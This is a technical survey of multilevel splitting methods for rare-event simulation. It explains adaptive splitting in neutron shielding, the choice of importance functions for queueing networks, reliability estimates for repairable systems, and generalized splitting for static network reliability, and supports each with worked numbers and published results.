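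Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, cites proofs that the estimate is unbiased for any number of paths and any number of replacements per round, even though the same paths set the thresholds and supply the estimate. These proofs assume that peaks vary continuously and that the program can draw new, independent paths that are certain to pass the current threshold. Before these proofs, L'Ecuyer and colleagues described an early version of the method as biased.

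The proof is short if the program replaces only the lowest path in each round. Let γ be the probability of reaching the target. We measure the height of a level as −ln of the probability that a path peaks above it, so the target has height −ln γ. On this scale, the amount by which a path's peak exceeds the current threshold has an exponential distribution with average 1. The lowest of n such peaks exceeds it by 1/n on average. The number J of replacements needed to reach the target therefore has a Poisson distribution with average −n ln γ. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, so the final estimate is (1 − 1/n)ᴶ, and its average is exactly γ.

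The same calculation gives a squared relative error of about −ln γ/n. For a one-in-a-million event, getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 1,400 initial paths and 19,200 replacements, or 20,600 paths in all. The six-stage scheme with ideal thresholds needed 32,400 trials. The adaptive method needs fewer because it keeps successful paths instead of starting every stage with new ones. However, replacing one path at a time takes thousands of rounds, which must run in sequence.

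### Back to shielding

In 2017, Louvin, Dumonteil and colleagues brought adaptive splitting to radiation shielding by adding it to TRIPOLI-4, a French program for simulating neutrons and other particles (*Adaptive multilevel splitting for Monte Carlo particle transport*).

The program first simulates n particles with their natural probabilities and stores every collision. It ranks each particle by its most important collision, using an importance function that the user supplies. It then deletes the lowest-ranked particles and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy repeats the survivor's history up to the first collision beyond the new threshold, then continues with fresh random numbers. Because a neutron jumps from one collision to the next, that collision may lie well past the threshold.

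All the particles share one weight, which the program multiplies after each round by the fraction of particles that survived. Two particles can have the same rank, for instance if neither got beyond the source. Because the program deletes every particle at or below the threshold, ties can make it delete more than the user asked for, and it adjusts the weight to match. If all the particles have the same rank, there is no higher-ranked particle to copy, so the program stops, usually with an estimate of zero.

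In the first test, a 2 MeV neutron source and a detector were at opposite corners of a helium-filled box 10 cm wide, with a thick boron cylinder between them. Few neutrons could get through the boron, so most of those that reached the detector went around it. Louvin and colleagues ran each method for 48 hours, starting every adaptive simulation with 10,000 neutrons. They tried two importance functions. One used only the distance to the detector, and the other was a map, calculated in advance by TRIPOLI-4, that also accounted for a neutron's direction and energy. The table shows the figure of merit relative to crude simulation.

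| Share of neutrons replaced per round | Distance to detector | Calculated map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (one neutron) | 9 | 55 |
| 0.1% | 59 | 476 |
| 1% | 116 | 1,372 |
| 10% | 167 | 1,385 |
| 50% | 152 | 1,359 |

Replacing one neutron at a time gave the smallest error per simulation, but each simulation took so many rounds that few could finish in 48 hours. Replacing any share of the neutrons between 1% and 50% per round worked about equally well. This is a much wider margin for error than fixed splitting allows in choosing R, the number of copies. Louvin and colleagues warn that the margin may be narrower in other problems. If particles must pass through a small opening, replacing too many at once can put the thresholds so far apart that no simulated particle reaches the opening.

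The second test was a more traditional shield, three metres of water. In 65 hours, crude simulation could not estimate the number of neutrons beyond 160 cm. Adaptive splitting produced estimates up to the far end, even though its importance function was just the distance from the source. Splitting was about a thousand times as efficient as crude simulation at 160 cm, but less efficient within the first 70 cm, where plenty of neutrons arrive without splitting. The calculated map improved the result at the far end by a factor of up to four.

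These gains are relative to crude simulation. Louvin and colleagues showed that the method needs little tuning, but they did not compare it with well-tuned weight windows, which also greatly outperform crude simulation. Their results therefore do not show that it is faster than the best established methods.

Adaptive splitting also has an advantage when a detector records the total energy that each source particle deposits. One photon may pass through the detector twice, and the two deposits count as a single event. Methods that change weights during the simulation have to track all the descendants of each source particle to combine their deposits correctly. In adaptive splitting, all particles have the same weight at the end, and the program never deletes one that has reached the detector. It can therefore add up the deposits as in a crude simulation and apply the common weight afterward.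 In a six-hour test with a sodium source and a germanium detector, the method recorded high-energy events that were missing from the crude simulation.

*Accelerating Monte Carlo Shielding Calculations in TRIPOLI-4 with a Deterministic Adjoint Flux* (2019) describes adaptive splitting as one of TRIPOLI-4's two main methods for shielding problems, along with the exponential transform. *Simulation of the DD, TT and DT JET neutron streaming experiments* (2024) reports its later use to simulate how neutrons streamed out of JET, an experimental fusion reactor in England, during experiments in 2019 and 2021.

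## Choosing a measure of progress toward the rare event

Every version of splitting decides which histories to copy by using an importance function, which assigns a number to the current state. Well-spaced thresholds and the right number of copies are little help if this function measures the wrong kind of progress. For a single queue, its length works well. For a network of queues, many functions are plausible, and a poor choice can make a typical estimate dozens of times too low.

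### One queue and two

A queue that grows one customer at a time has to pass 50 before it reaches 100, and a longer queue always has a better chance of reaching 100 than a shorter one. In a single-server queue with a load of 0.5, for example, a queue of x customers has a probability of (2ˣ − 1)/(2ᴸ − 1) of reaching L before it empties. Any function that rises with x ranks the states in the same order as this probability, so the user only has to decide how to space the thresholds. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002) say in *On the importance function in splitting simulation* that equal spacing is right for the high thresholds if the chance of reaching a given length falls exponentially.

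In a network of two queues, the state is a pair of queue lengths, which can be plotted as a point on a grid, and a threshold is a line across the grid. If the rare event is that queue 2 reaches 100 customers, the lines might mark fixed lengths of queue 2, fixed totals for both queues, or fixed values of a weighted sum. States on the same line count as equally promising, so each choice groups the states differently.

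### The ideal function

Let h(x) be the probability that a simulation now in state x will reach the rare event before the network empties. Shielding analysts approximate this quantity with the adjoint equation.

Garvels and colleagues explain why thresholds should follow h. Suppose r independent paths cross a threshold, each in a different state, and the program makes n copies of each. Let P be the success probability from a randomly chosen crossing state, and let p be its average. The variance of the observed success rate is then

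[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × Var(P)]/r.

Making more copies shrinks the p(1 − p)/n term but not Var(P), the variation in the chance of success between crossing states. Var(P) is zero if every state on the threshold has the same chance of success. This holds at every stage, so each threshold should consist of states with equal h. Any increasing function of h groups the states in the same way. Garvels and colleagues use the logarithm of h, scaled so that h grows by their recommended factor of e² from one threshold to the next.

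As with the shield, h is hard to use because its value at the starting state is the probability the user wants to estimate. For two queues of up to 100 customers, h has about 10,000 values, which a computer can find by solving linear equations, but for ten such queues it has about 10²⁰, too many to solve for. *Hitting probabilities of constrained random walks representing tandem networks* gives an explicit formula that approximates such probabilities from almost every starting state, but a user who has that formula has little need to simulate.

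In practice, the user has to substitute an importance function for a state's true importance, and Villén Altamirano, Casilari Pérez and Reyes-Lecuona (2014) therefore distinguish the two. As in shielding, a rough importance function can work well.

### A failure with two queues

Glasserman and colleagues tested splitting on a *tandem network*, in which customers wait in queue 1 for one server and then in queue 2 for another. The rare event was queue 2 reaching b customers before the network emptied. They measured progress by the length of queue 2 alone, with a threshold at every second customer, and continued four paths from each crossing. Each run took about 1,000 seconds, and they calculated the true probabilities separately.

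Server 2 had a load of 0.5 throughout. Server 1 had a load of 0.25 in one set of runs, which made queue 2 the bottleneck, and 0.75 in the other, which made queue 1 the bottleneck.

| Bottleneck | b | True probability | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue 2 | 20 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% |
| Queue 2 | 60 | 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9% |
| Queue 2 | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ | 20% |
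| Queue 1 | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9% |
| Queue 1 | 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 73% |
| Queue 1 | 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | 188% |

The estimate for 100 customers was 7% too low when queue 2 was the bottleneck, well within the reported error, but it was too low by a factor of 40 when queue 1 was the bottleneck.

The two cases differ in how queue 2 fills up. Queue 2 normally drains faster than it fills, so it reaches 100 only after a long, heavy inflow from queue 1, its only source of customers. If server 1 is fast, it passes a burst of arrivals straight on and queue 1 stays short, but if it is slow, many customers have to collect in queue 1 before queue 2 can reach 100.

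Running the network backwards in time shows roughly how many customers queue 1 holds before queue 2 starts growing to 100. The reversed process is another tandem network, in which customers enter at queue 2 and leave from queue 1, and the rare build-up in queue 2 becomes ordinary draining. If one customer arrives per minute on average, loads of 0.75 and 0.5 mean that the servers at queues 1 and 2 can handle 4/3 and 2 customers per minute. In reverse, queue 2 starts at 100, gains one customer per minute and loses two, so it empties in about 100 minutes. Queue 1 receives two customers per minute and passes on 4/3, so it grows by 2/3 of a customer per minute and holds about 67 when queue 2 is empty.

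In forward time, the likely route is that queue 1 grows to about 67 while queue 2 stays short, and then queue 1 drains as queue 2 climbs to 100. When queue 2 passes 50, about 33 customers should still be in queue 1.

Most paths that get queue 2 to 50 follow a smaller version of the same route, in which queue 1 builds up to about 33 and is empty by the time queue 2 reaches 50. The thresholds ignore queue 1, so the program copies these paths as readily as the rare ones that still have customers in queue 1. Nearly all the copies then have to get queue 2 from 50 to 100 without a backlog in queue 1 to feed it.

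### How the failure shows, or stays hidden

The estimate is still unbiased. Very rarely, a starting path builds up a large stock in queue 1 and produces an enormous number of successes, which raises the average over many runs to the true value. A run without such a path gives an estimate that is far too low. Garvels and colleagues call this *apparent bias*.

The reported errors gave some warning. They seem to be half-widths of 99% confidence intervals, because one run elsewhere in the Glasserman paper has an error of 258%, the largest possible half-width, which occurs when a single starting path supplies the whole estimate. By the same arithmetic, an error of 188% means the estimate was no more reliable than one based on two equally productive starting paths. Even so, the interval was too narrow to include the true probability, which was 14 times its upper end.

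The problem also showed in the number of surviving paths, which should stay roughly constant on average if R is right. When queue 1 is the bottleneck, the true probabilities imply an average of one success per starting path for all three targets, but the estimates correspond to 1.0 for 20 customers, 0.28 for 60 and 0.025 for 100. Someone who didn't know the true values might blame this decline on too little splitting and raise R, which would mostly produce more copies of the wrong paths.

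The method can also fail without warning. Suppose queue 1 is long in one of every thousand paths that cross a threshold. Those paths then have a 1/10 chance of success, while the others have a 1/100,000 chance, so the average is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The program saves 100 crossing states and makes 100,000 copies of each. Nine times in ten, none of the 100 states has a long queue 1. The run then records about 100 successes and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is 11 times too low. The apparent relative error is 10%, but the method's true relative error is about 290%.

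Adding up the successes by ancestor does not help here, although it can reveal when closely related copies make an estimate look more precise than it is. The 100 successes descend from about 63 different crossing states, and the scatter among those states also suggests an error of 10%. A small number of distinct ancestors is a sign of trouble, but the important states can be missing even when the number is large.

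Repeating the run is more informative. In ten independent runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one includes a path with a long queue 1, and any run that does will give an estimate about 100 times higher than the rest. Discarding that estimate as an outlier would be a mistake, because it contains most of the information about the true answer. Trying a different importance function is also useful, because it may favour a route that the original one neglects.

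Milder failures are harder to spot. In a test by Garvels and colleagues with two equally fast servers, thresholds on queue 2 alone gave an estimate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ with a stated error of 10%. A better importance function gave 7.2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ with an error of 3%. The first estimate is about three of its own standard errors below the second, although it looks plausible on its own.

### Finding good thresholds by running time backwards

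Garvels and colleagues also use time reversal to estimate h. The method relies on the long-run probability π(x) of each state x, which has a simple formula for *Jackson networks*, a common queueing model with random, memoryless arrivals and service times. For example, in a tandem network with loads ρ₁ and ρ₂, the probability of i customers in queue 1 and j in queue 2 is proportional to ρ₁ⁱρ₂ʲ.

1. Start the reversed network in a state z where the rare event has just happened.
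2. Run it until it empties. This takes no luck, because the queues drain naturally.
3. Give the part of the run between z and an earlier state x a weight of π(z)/π(x). The forward probability of any path from x to z equals its backward probability times this ratio.
4. Average the weighted results over many runs to estimate h(x).
5. Use these estimates to place the thresholds for an ordinary splitting simulation.

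The user usually doesn't know how likely each starting state z is when the rare event first occurs, so Garvels and colleagues draw z according to its long-run probability. The resulting estimates of h are slightly wrong, so they cannot be the final answer, but they are accurate enough for placing thresholds.

The table shows how long each method would take to reach a relative error of 10% on the computer used in the paper, calculated from the paper's efficiency figures. Queue 1 is the bottleneck and has limited room. The rare event is that queue 2 reaches the target before it empties.

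| Target for queue 2 | Probability | Thresholds on queue 2 alone | h estimated by time reversal | h calculated numerically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 78 hours | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 75 | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹ | 75 hours | 11 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵² | 970 hours | 14 hours | 85 minutes |

For 100 customers, time reversal makes splitting about 70 times as efficient, and using numerical values of h makes it nearly 700 times as efficient. The times for thresholds on queue 2 alone are uncertain because they depend on an estimated variance, which may not account for the rare paths that reach the event.

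With three queues in a row, calculating h was no longer practical. The large number of states also made the time-reversal estimates noisy, so Garvels and colleagues had to smooth them. For an event with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, splitting with the smoothed estimates was still about 370 times as efficient as splitting with thresholds on the last queue alone.

### Weighted sums of the queues

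*Importance functions for restart simulation of general Jackson networks* (Villén-Altamirano, 2010) derives formulas for the importance function in networks of many shapes, which are more convenient than a table of estimates. The derivation uses rough approximations, but the functions were good enough to estimate very low probabilities accurately in a short time. A later program, *Network simulator using the RESTART method*, automatically applies these formulas and extensions of them to other kinds of network. It also suggests thresholds and numbers of retrials for a pilot run, and it estimates probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁵.

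*Large-deviations theory*, the mathematics of how very unlikely events happen, can be used to test a proposed function. In *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998), Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues showed that thresholds need to be consistent with the most likely route to the rare event. They also found that splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency even when the thresholds seem appropriate.

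One of their examples was the probability that both queues of a tandem network exceed n customers at the same time. The length of the shorter queue performed very poorly as a measure of progress, even though it seems a natural choice. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis* (Dean and Dupuis, 2009) explained why. If the probability of getting from state x to state y is p, a path should split into no more than about 1/p copies on the way. For a probability of one in a million, the limit is about a million copies. An importance function that satisfies this condition for every pair of states is called a *subsolution*. If the function breaks the condition, the average number of paths grows exponentially with n.

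Suppose customers arrive at a rate of 1 and the two servers work at rates of 3 and 2. Each increase of 1 in n makes the event about six times rarer, so a user who measures progress by the shorter queue would split each path six ways whenever that queue grows by one. But once queue 1 is long, queue 2 usually grows anyway, because server 1 sends it customers faster than server 2 can serve them. Splitting six ways at each step then makes the number of paths explode.

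Dean and Dupuis replaced the shorter queue with a weighted sum, log 3 times the length of queue 1 plus log 2 times the length of queue 2. This amounts to splitting three ways for each additional customer in queue 1 and two ways for each in queue 2. All states on a threshold have the same long-run probability. For n = 30, the true probability is 2.64 × 10⁻²³. Their 20,000 runs took 11 minutes in total and gave an estimate of 2.66 × 10⁻²³, with a standard error of 0.06 × 10⁻²³.

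The condition also sets an upper limit on the total amount of splitting. Splitting up to the limit gives the lowest variance as the event gets rarer, but the number of paths can still grow slowly. Dean and Dupuis therefore tried slightly less splitting. When they estimated the probability that a network with two equally fast servers reaches 50 customers in total, multiplying the importance function by 0.93 cut the computing time from 95 to 11 seconds. Although the standard error rose from 5% to 8%, the simulation became more than three times as efficient.

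Their argument for weighted sums also appears to cover the overflow of queue 2, although they did not test it. With loads of 0.75 and 0.5, the weights would be log(4/3) for queue 1 and log 2 for queue 2. A path that gets queue 2 to 50 with 33 customers still in queue 1 would then be split about 13,000 times as much as one that gets there with queue 1 empty. Thresholds on queue 2 alone would split both paths equally. *The design and analysis of a generalized RESTART/DPR algorithm* (2011) extends this kind of analysis to RESTART.

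### How much the user needs to know

Splitting has a reputation for needing little knowledge of the system. Glasserman and colleagues wrote that RESTART "appears to require rather little analysis or model structure". Zimmermann chose RESTART in *RESTART Simulation of Colored Stochastic Petri Nets* partly because it needs less information about the model than importance sampling does.

Getting an unbiased estimate from splitting requires little more than a program that can simulate the system, save its state and restart it, but getting a precise estimate requires more. After the two-queue test, Glasserman and colleagues concluded that using splitting properly in several dimensions requires an understanding of how the rare event happens, as importance sampling often does. Garvels and colleagues reached the same conclusion. On their two-queue problem, importance sampling was more efficient than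 splitting, even when splitting used the ideal measure of progress.

Splitting can work with a less precise version of that understanding, however. Dean and Dupuis note that importance sampling requires a smoother subsolution than splitting does. A bad choice in importance sampling can also give a few histories very large weights, while the weights in their splitting method never exceed one. *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* describes an efficient splitting scheme based on large-deviations analysis alone, in a setting where importance sampling sometimes needs further modifications.

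Zimmermann's own example shows how easily a user can overlook part of the state. It models a factory that receives parts from its suppliers, and the rare event is that the factory runs out of parts. The importance function was (20 − parts in stock)/2, which ignores parts already on their way. A factory with two parts left is much less likely to run out if a delivery is about to arrive than if none is on its way. The simulation took 19 seconds and estimated the probability of running out at 2.67 × 10⁻⁶. This may well be accurate, but Zimmermann had no exact value to compare it with.

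### Deriving the function from the model

Zimmermann called deriving a good importance function automatically an open research problem. One approach derives the function from the model's description. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) starts from a diagram of how component failures combine to make a system fail. The method gives each part of the diagram a local importance function, then combines these layer by layer into one function for the whole system.

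A list of which components are working may still leave out how long a repair will take. Suppose a system fails if its backup pump breaks while the main pump is under repair. The system is in much more danger with ten hours of repair left than with one minute left, although the same pump is out of service in both cases. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) introduced a way to derive an importance function that accounts for the current values of timers, such as the one for this repair. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) classifies ways to measure how far a state is from the rare event when timers matter. The importance function can also mark states from which the event is impossible, so the program need not spend more time on them.

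Another approach is to learn h from simulations. Chemists who simulate molecules call h the *committor*, the probability that a molecule will reach its product state before returning to its initial state. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, train a neural network to approximate it. They alternate between training and adaptive multilevel splitting, which supplies examples of successful transitions. The user only has to specify the initial and product states. But the network can learn only from the transitions that splitting finds. If the early rounds miss an important route, as the thresholds on queue 2 did, the later rounds may miss it too.

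## Estimating failures of highly reliable systems and networks

An oil pipeline with reserve pumping power or a computer with duplicate processors fails only when several parts are broken at once. Repairs usually restore one broken part before the next one breaks, so a system built from ordinary parts can run for a very long time between failures. Engineers want to know its *unreliability*, the probability that it fails during a given period, or its *unavailability*, the long-run fraction of time it is down.

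### Counting the broken parts

Like a queue, a repairable system changes over time, so RESTART can copy its simulation whenever the system gets closer to failure. *RESTART simulation of non-Markov consecutive-k-out-of-n* (Villén-Altamirano, 2009) tests this on a line of 60 components that fails when four neighbours are broken at once. One such system is a pipeline whose pumps can push oil past three broken pumps but not past four. A pump lasts about 1,000 time units on average, and a repair takes about five. A pump works harder when the pumps just before it are broken, so its failure rate rises by 20% when one is broken and more than doubles when three are. A single repairer always works on the pump whose repair would most reduce the risk of system failure.

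The importance function comes from the system's *minimal cut sets*. These are groups of parts that bring the system down if they all fail, but not if any one of them still works. In the pipeline, every group of four neighbouring pumps is a minimal cut set, which makes 57 of them. The importance of a state is

(size of the smallest cut set) − (parts still working in the most endangered cut set).

For the pipeline, this is the largest number of broken pumps in any group of four neighbours. It is 0 when every pump works and 4 when the pipeline has failed.

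Cut sets can also differ in size. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano describe a network with eight links, in which four of the cut sets contain two links and eight contain three. The importance rises to 1 when one link of a two-link set fails or when two links of a three-link set fail, because one more failure could then bring down the network. The user has to list the cut sets but doesn't have to analyze how likely each one is. *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* automates this part too, deriving importance functions from the minimal cut sets of a diagram of component failures.

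Some states are more dangerous than others with the same number of broken pumps. Two broken pumps side by side are worse than two with a working pump between them, and a long repair queue makes either case worse. These differences turned out to be small in the pipeline. When Villén-Altamirano estimated the pipeline's unreliability over short periods, the importance function and the program's overhead together made RESTART only 1.3 to 2.4 times slower than the theoretical optimum.

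### Few jumps leave room for few thresholds

The small number of possible thresholds is a more serious limit. A queue passes through every length on its way to 100, but the pipeline goes from working perfectly to failing in four jumps. The program can't place another threshold between two broken pumps and three because no state exists between them.

The two systems also become reliable in different ways. Overflow gets rarer when the buffer gets longer, which adds stages. Pipeline failure gets rarer when the pumps get better, which keeps the number of stages the same but makes each one harder to pass. Harder stages require more trials. The table uses the formula for ideal splitting to show how many trials are needed for a 10% error, for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and equally difficult stages.

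| Stages | Probability of passing each | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude simulation) | 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.6 million |
| 3 | 0.001 | 899,000 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 66,000 |

Even two stages are far better than one. But if the number of stages is fixed at three, estimating the probability of an event a thousand times rarer takes ten times as many trials, compared with less than twice as many when the thresholds can be placed freely.

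Villén-Altamirano's measurements follow this pattern. The next table gives results for the long-run unavailability of two pipelines, one that fails when four neighbouring pumps are broken and one that fails when six are. The runs with lower unavailability used more reliable pumps. Each run continued until the 95% confidence interval was within about 10% of the estimate. The spacing loss is the factor by which badly spaced thresholds slow RESTART.

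| Broken neighbours needed for failure | Thresholds | Unavailability | Spacing loss | Computing time | Gain over crude simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 | 4 s | 38 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 | 12 s | 1,300 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 35 | 35 s | 14,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.2 | 30 s | 970,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 15 | 84 s | 110 million |

In the four-pump pipeline, making the pumps ten times as reliable raised the spacing loss from 2.6 to 35. The six-pump pipeline allows two more thresholds, and its loss was only 5.2, even though its event was ten times rarer than that of the four-pump pipeline with the more reliable pumps.

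These runs have no threshold at one broken pump, because when every pump works, the next event can only be a breakdown. The simulation would cross such a threshold constantly and gain nothing. The threshold is useful for estimating unreliability over a short period, because most runs end before any pump breaks. Including it gave the six-pump pipeline five thresholds, and RESTART estimated an unreliability of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 13 minutes.

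The gains are partly extrapolations, because crude simulation could not finish the harder cases. Villén-Altamirano checked the estimates against crude simulation where feasible and against exact answers for two much smaller systems. He expected probabilities below about 10⁻²⁰ to need much more computing, because the spacing loss keeps growing.

### Where importance sampling does better

L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin wrote in 2007 that splitting was not appropriate for highly reliable systems because they have too few thresholds. This seems right for systems with very reliable parts and one spare for each, but too strong for systems with ordinary parts and several spares. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano suggest treating importance sampling and RESTART as complementary, using importance sampling for the first kind of system and RESTART for the second.

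Results in Tuffin (2015), *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, support this division. *Balanced failure biasing* is a standard form of importance sampling for repairable systems. Whenever a component is broken, the method raises the probability that the next event is another breakdown rather than a repair to a fixed value between 0.5 and 0.9, and divides that probability equally among the possible breakdowns. Tuffin applied it to a system with three types of component, which fails when fewer than two components of any type still work. With six components of each type, the method estimated the probability of failure before full repair at 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, and the true value was 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With twelve of each type and the same failure rates, the estimate was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and the true value was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸.

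The larger system fails only if eleven components of one type break, which rarely happens in simulations that spread breakdowns equally over the three types. Importance sampling can still work if the user knows more about the system. Tuffin also reports a version that steers each simulation along the most probable route to failure, which gave an estimate of 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸.

Counting failed components works less well as an importance function when the components differ greatly in reliability. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano used RESTART on a network of 56 links with 107 components of three kinds. It estimated failure probabilities down to about 10⁻¹¹ in short or moderate computing times, but the loss of efficiency from the importance function was high. For a given number of failed components, the network is most likely to fail when the more reliable links of a cut set have already failed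 and the less reliable ones still work. These states are also the least common, so the simulation seldom reaches one it can copy.

### Lifetimes drawn in advance

Drawing lifetimes in advance causes the same problem for RESTART as drawing burst lengths in advance. A simulation usually draws a pump's whole lifetime when the pump starts running, so pump 17 would fail at the same instant in every copy.

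Villén-Altamirano therefore redraws the remaining lifetimes and repair times at the start of each retrial, given how long each has already lasted. This is simple for memoryless lifetimes, where age makes no difference. For other distributions, the program can draw complete lifetimes until one exceeds the part's age and then subtract that age, but this may take many attempts for an old part. Using a numerical table instead made some runs up to 3.7 times faster.

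The failure probability in such models depends strongly on the age of the components. In one test, a pump's failure rate grew in proportion to its age. Over 25 time units, a pipeline of new pumps had a failure probability below 10⁻¹², compared with 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ for a pipeline whose pumps were already 640 units old.

The redrawing changes decisions the program has already made without changing anything that has happened in the system. For some problems, the program makes every random decision at the start, so this is the only kind of change possible.

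### A network with no history

*Static network reliability* is the probability that working links connect two chosen points in a network when each link fails with some small probability q. Links do not fail later and are not repaired. Computing this probability exactly may require checking every combination of working and failed links, and there are about a billion combinations for 30 links and about 10³⁰ for 100.

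A popular test case is the dodecahedron, a network with 20 nodes and 30 links in which three links meet at every node. The two chosen nodes are far apart. It takes at least three failed links to separate them, and only two sets of three will do: the three links at one chosen node, or the three at the other. For small q, the probability of disconnection is therefore close to 2q³. The next contribution comes from six sets of four links, each of which cuts off a chosen node together with one of its neighbours. With q = 10⁻³, the two terms give

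2q³ + 6q⁴ = 2.006 × 10⁻⁹.

Crude simulation would need about 50 billion random networks to estimate this with a 10% error.

Splitting faces two obstacles. A simulated network is a fixed set of 30 yes-or-no outcomes, so a copy has no remaining random steps that could make it turn out differently. The obvious measure of progress, the number of failed links in the cut set closest to failing, also has only four values, from 0 to 3, so there are again too few thresholds.

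An artificial clock removes part of the difficulty. Cancela, Murray and Rubino (2008), in *Splitting in Source–Terminal Network Reliability Estimation*, start every link broken and repair it at a memoryless random time. They set the repair rates so that each link's probability of working at time 1 is exactly its probability of working in the original network. If the two points are still disconnected at time 0.5, say, the network can be copied and each copy can receive different repairs from then on, though the copies still share every repair made before the split. Murray and Cancela (2008), in *Monte Carlo Splitting Technique for source-terminal Network Reliability Estimation*, report relative errors of a few percent and found that the method's performance depended little on the network's parameters.

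### Generalized splitting

*Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* (Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues, 2013) also uses repair times, but treats them as a list of numbers that the program may revise at any stage. A list's score is the time when repaired links first connect the two points. If the score is above 1, they are disconnected in the static network.

1. In a pilot run, choose levels between 0 and 1 such that about half the lists that pass one level also pass the next. The last level is 1.
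2. Draw two lists of repair times at random, and keep those whose score is above the first level.
3. From each list kept, take two steps of a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes. Every step alters the repair times in a way that keeps the score above the current level.
4. Of the lists visited, keep those whose score is above the next level.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last level. If there are k levels, divide the number of lists that pass the last one by 2ᵏ.
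6. Average the results of many independent runs.

A suitable change is *Gibbs sampling*, which redraws the links' repair times one at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose the current level is 0.5. For each link, the program checks whether the two points would be connected at time 0.5 if this link were working by then. If so, the new repair time must be later than 0.5. If not, the program draws it from the link's ordinary distribution without restriction.

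In the dodecahedron with q = 10⁻³ and memoryless repairs, the average repair time is 0.145. Suppose a list of repair times has the three links at one node repaired at 0.52, 0.60 and 0.71, and the rest of the network is in good order. Its score is 0.52. None of the three links may be repaired before 0.5, so each gets a new time of 0.5 plus a fresh random delay. The other 27 links get entirely new times, including those already repaired by 0.5. The earliest of the three new times at the node sets the new score, which has an even chance of being above 0.533, so 0.533 would suit as the level for the next stage.

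Repair times solve both problems. The program can change them in a copy, and they make the score vary continuously instead of taking only four values, so the user can place as many levels as necessary.

The estimate is exactly right on average as long as each change to a list preserves the distribution the list was drawn from. If the list before the change is a random draw from all lists that score above the current level, the list after it must be one too. Redrawing a link's time from its distribution given all the others satisfies this condition. Every list the chain visits then has the correct chance of passing the next level, which keeps the average right even if successive lists are very similar.

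### How well it does on the dodecahedron

Reaching 2 × 10⁻⁹ by halving the probability at each level takes 29 levels. If every change produced a completely new list, the formula for ideal splitting would give a relative error of about 380% for one run, which visits 58 lists on average. Reducing the error to 10% would then take about 1,440 runs and 84,000 lists, compared with 50 billion networks for crude simulation. In practice, each new list partly resembles the previous one, so more lists are needed.

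Importance sampling is better still on this network. Tuffin reports results for a method that samples the state of each link in turn, favouring the outcome that leads toward the most probable remaining cut set. The table compares its relative error for a single run with the ideal figure for splitting.

| q | Tuffin's estimate of the disconnection probability | Importance sampling, one run | Ideal splitting, one run |
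|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.90 × 10⁻³ | 120% | 200% |
| 0.01 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 310% |
| 0.001 | 2.008 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7% | 380% |
| 0.0001 | 2.001 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7% | 440% |

At q = 0.001, even ideal splitting would need more than 4,000 times as many runs as importance sampling for the same precision. An importance sampling run took about 16 times as long as drawing one network at random, but was less work than visiting 58 lists. As the links get more reliable, splitting needs more levels, while the error of importance sampling shrinks because it targets the two smallest cut sets, which account for nearly all disconnections.

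The ranking of methods changes when a network is very large and its links are not especially reliable. Disconnection is then rare because so many paths join the points, and it can happen in an enormous number of ways, none of which dominates. In *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula*, Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015) prefer importance sampling or a method based on the order of repairs for networks of moderate size with extremely small failure probabilities. For very large networks, the best method they know is generalized splitting, which has handled several thousand links and failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵.

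Generalized splitting also adapts to links that fail together. In *Dependent Failures in Highly Reliable Static Networks*, Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2012) let the nodes of the dodecahedron fail as well, and when a node fails, so do its three links. The program then uses a list of 50 random times, one for each link and each node. They also reversed the process, so that all links work at first and shocks remove them. To change a list, the program now picks a random direction in the 50-dimensional space of lists and moves a random distance along it, but keeps the old list if the move would violate the current level. It makes 30 such attempts to produce each new list.

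### Markov chain moves in place of future randomness

Copies of a neutron diverge because each has its own later collisions, and copies of a queue diverge because each receives its own later arrivals. If all the random numbers were drawn at the start, the copies would stay identical, so the program has to change them with Markov chain moves that keep them at or above the current level. Splitting then works for any model that turns random inputs into a score, even one that does not evolve over time.

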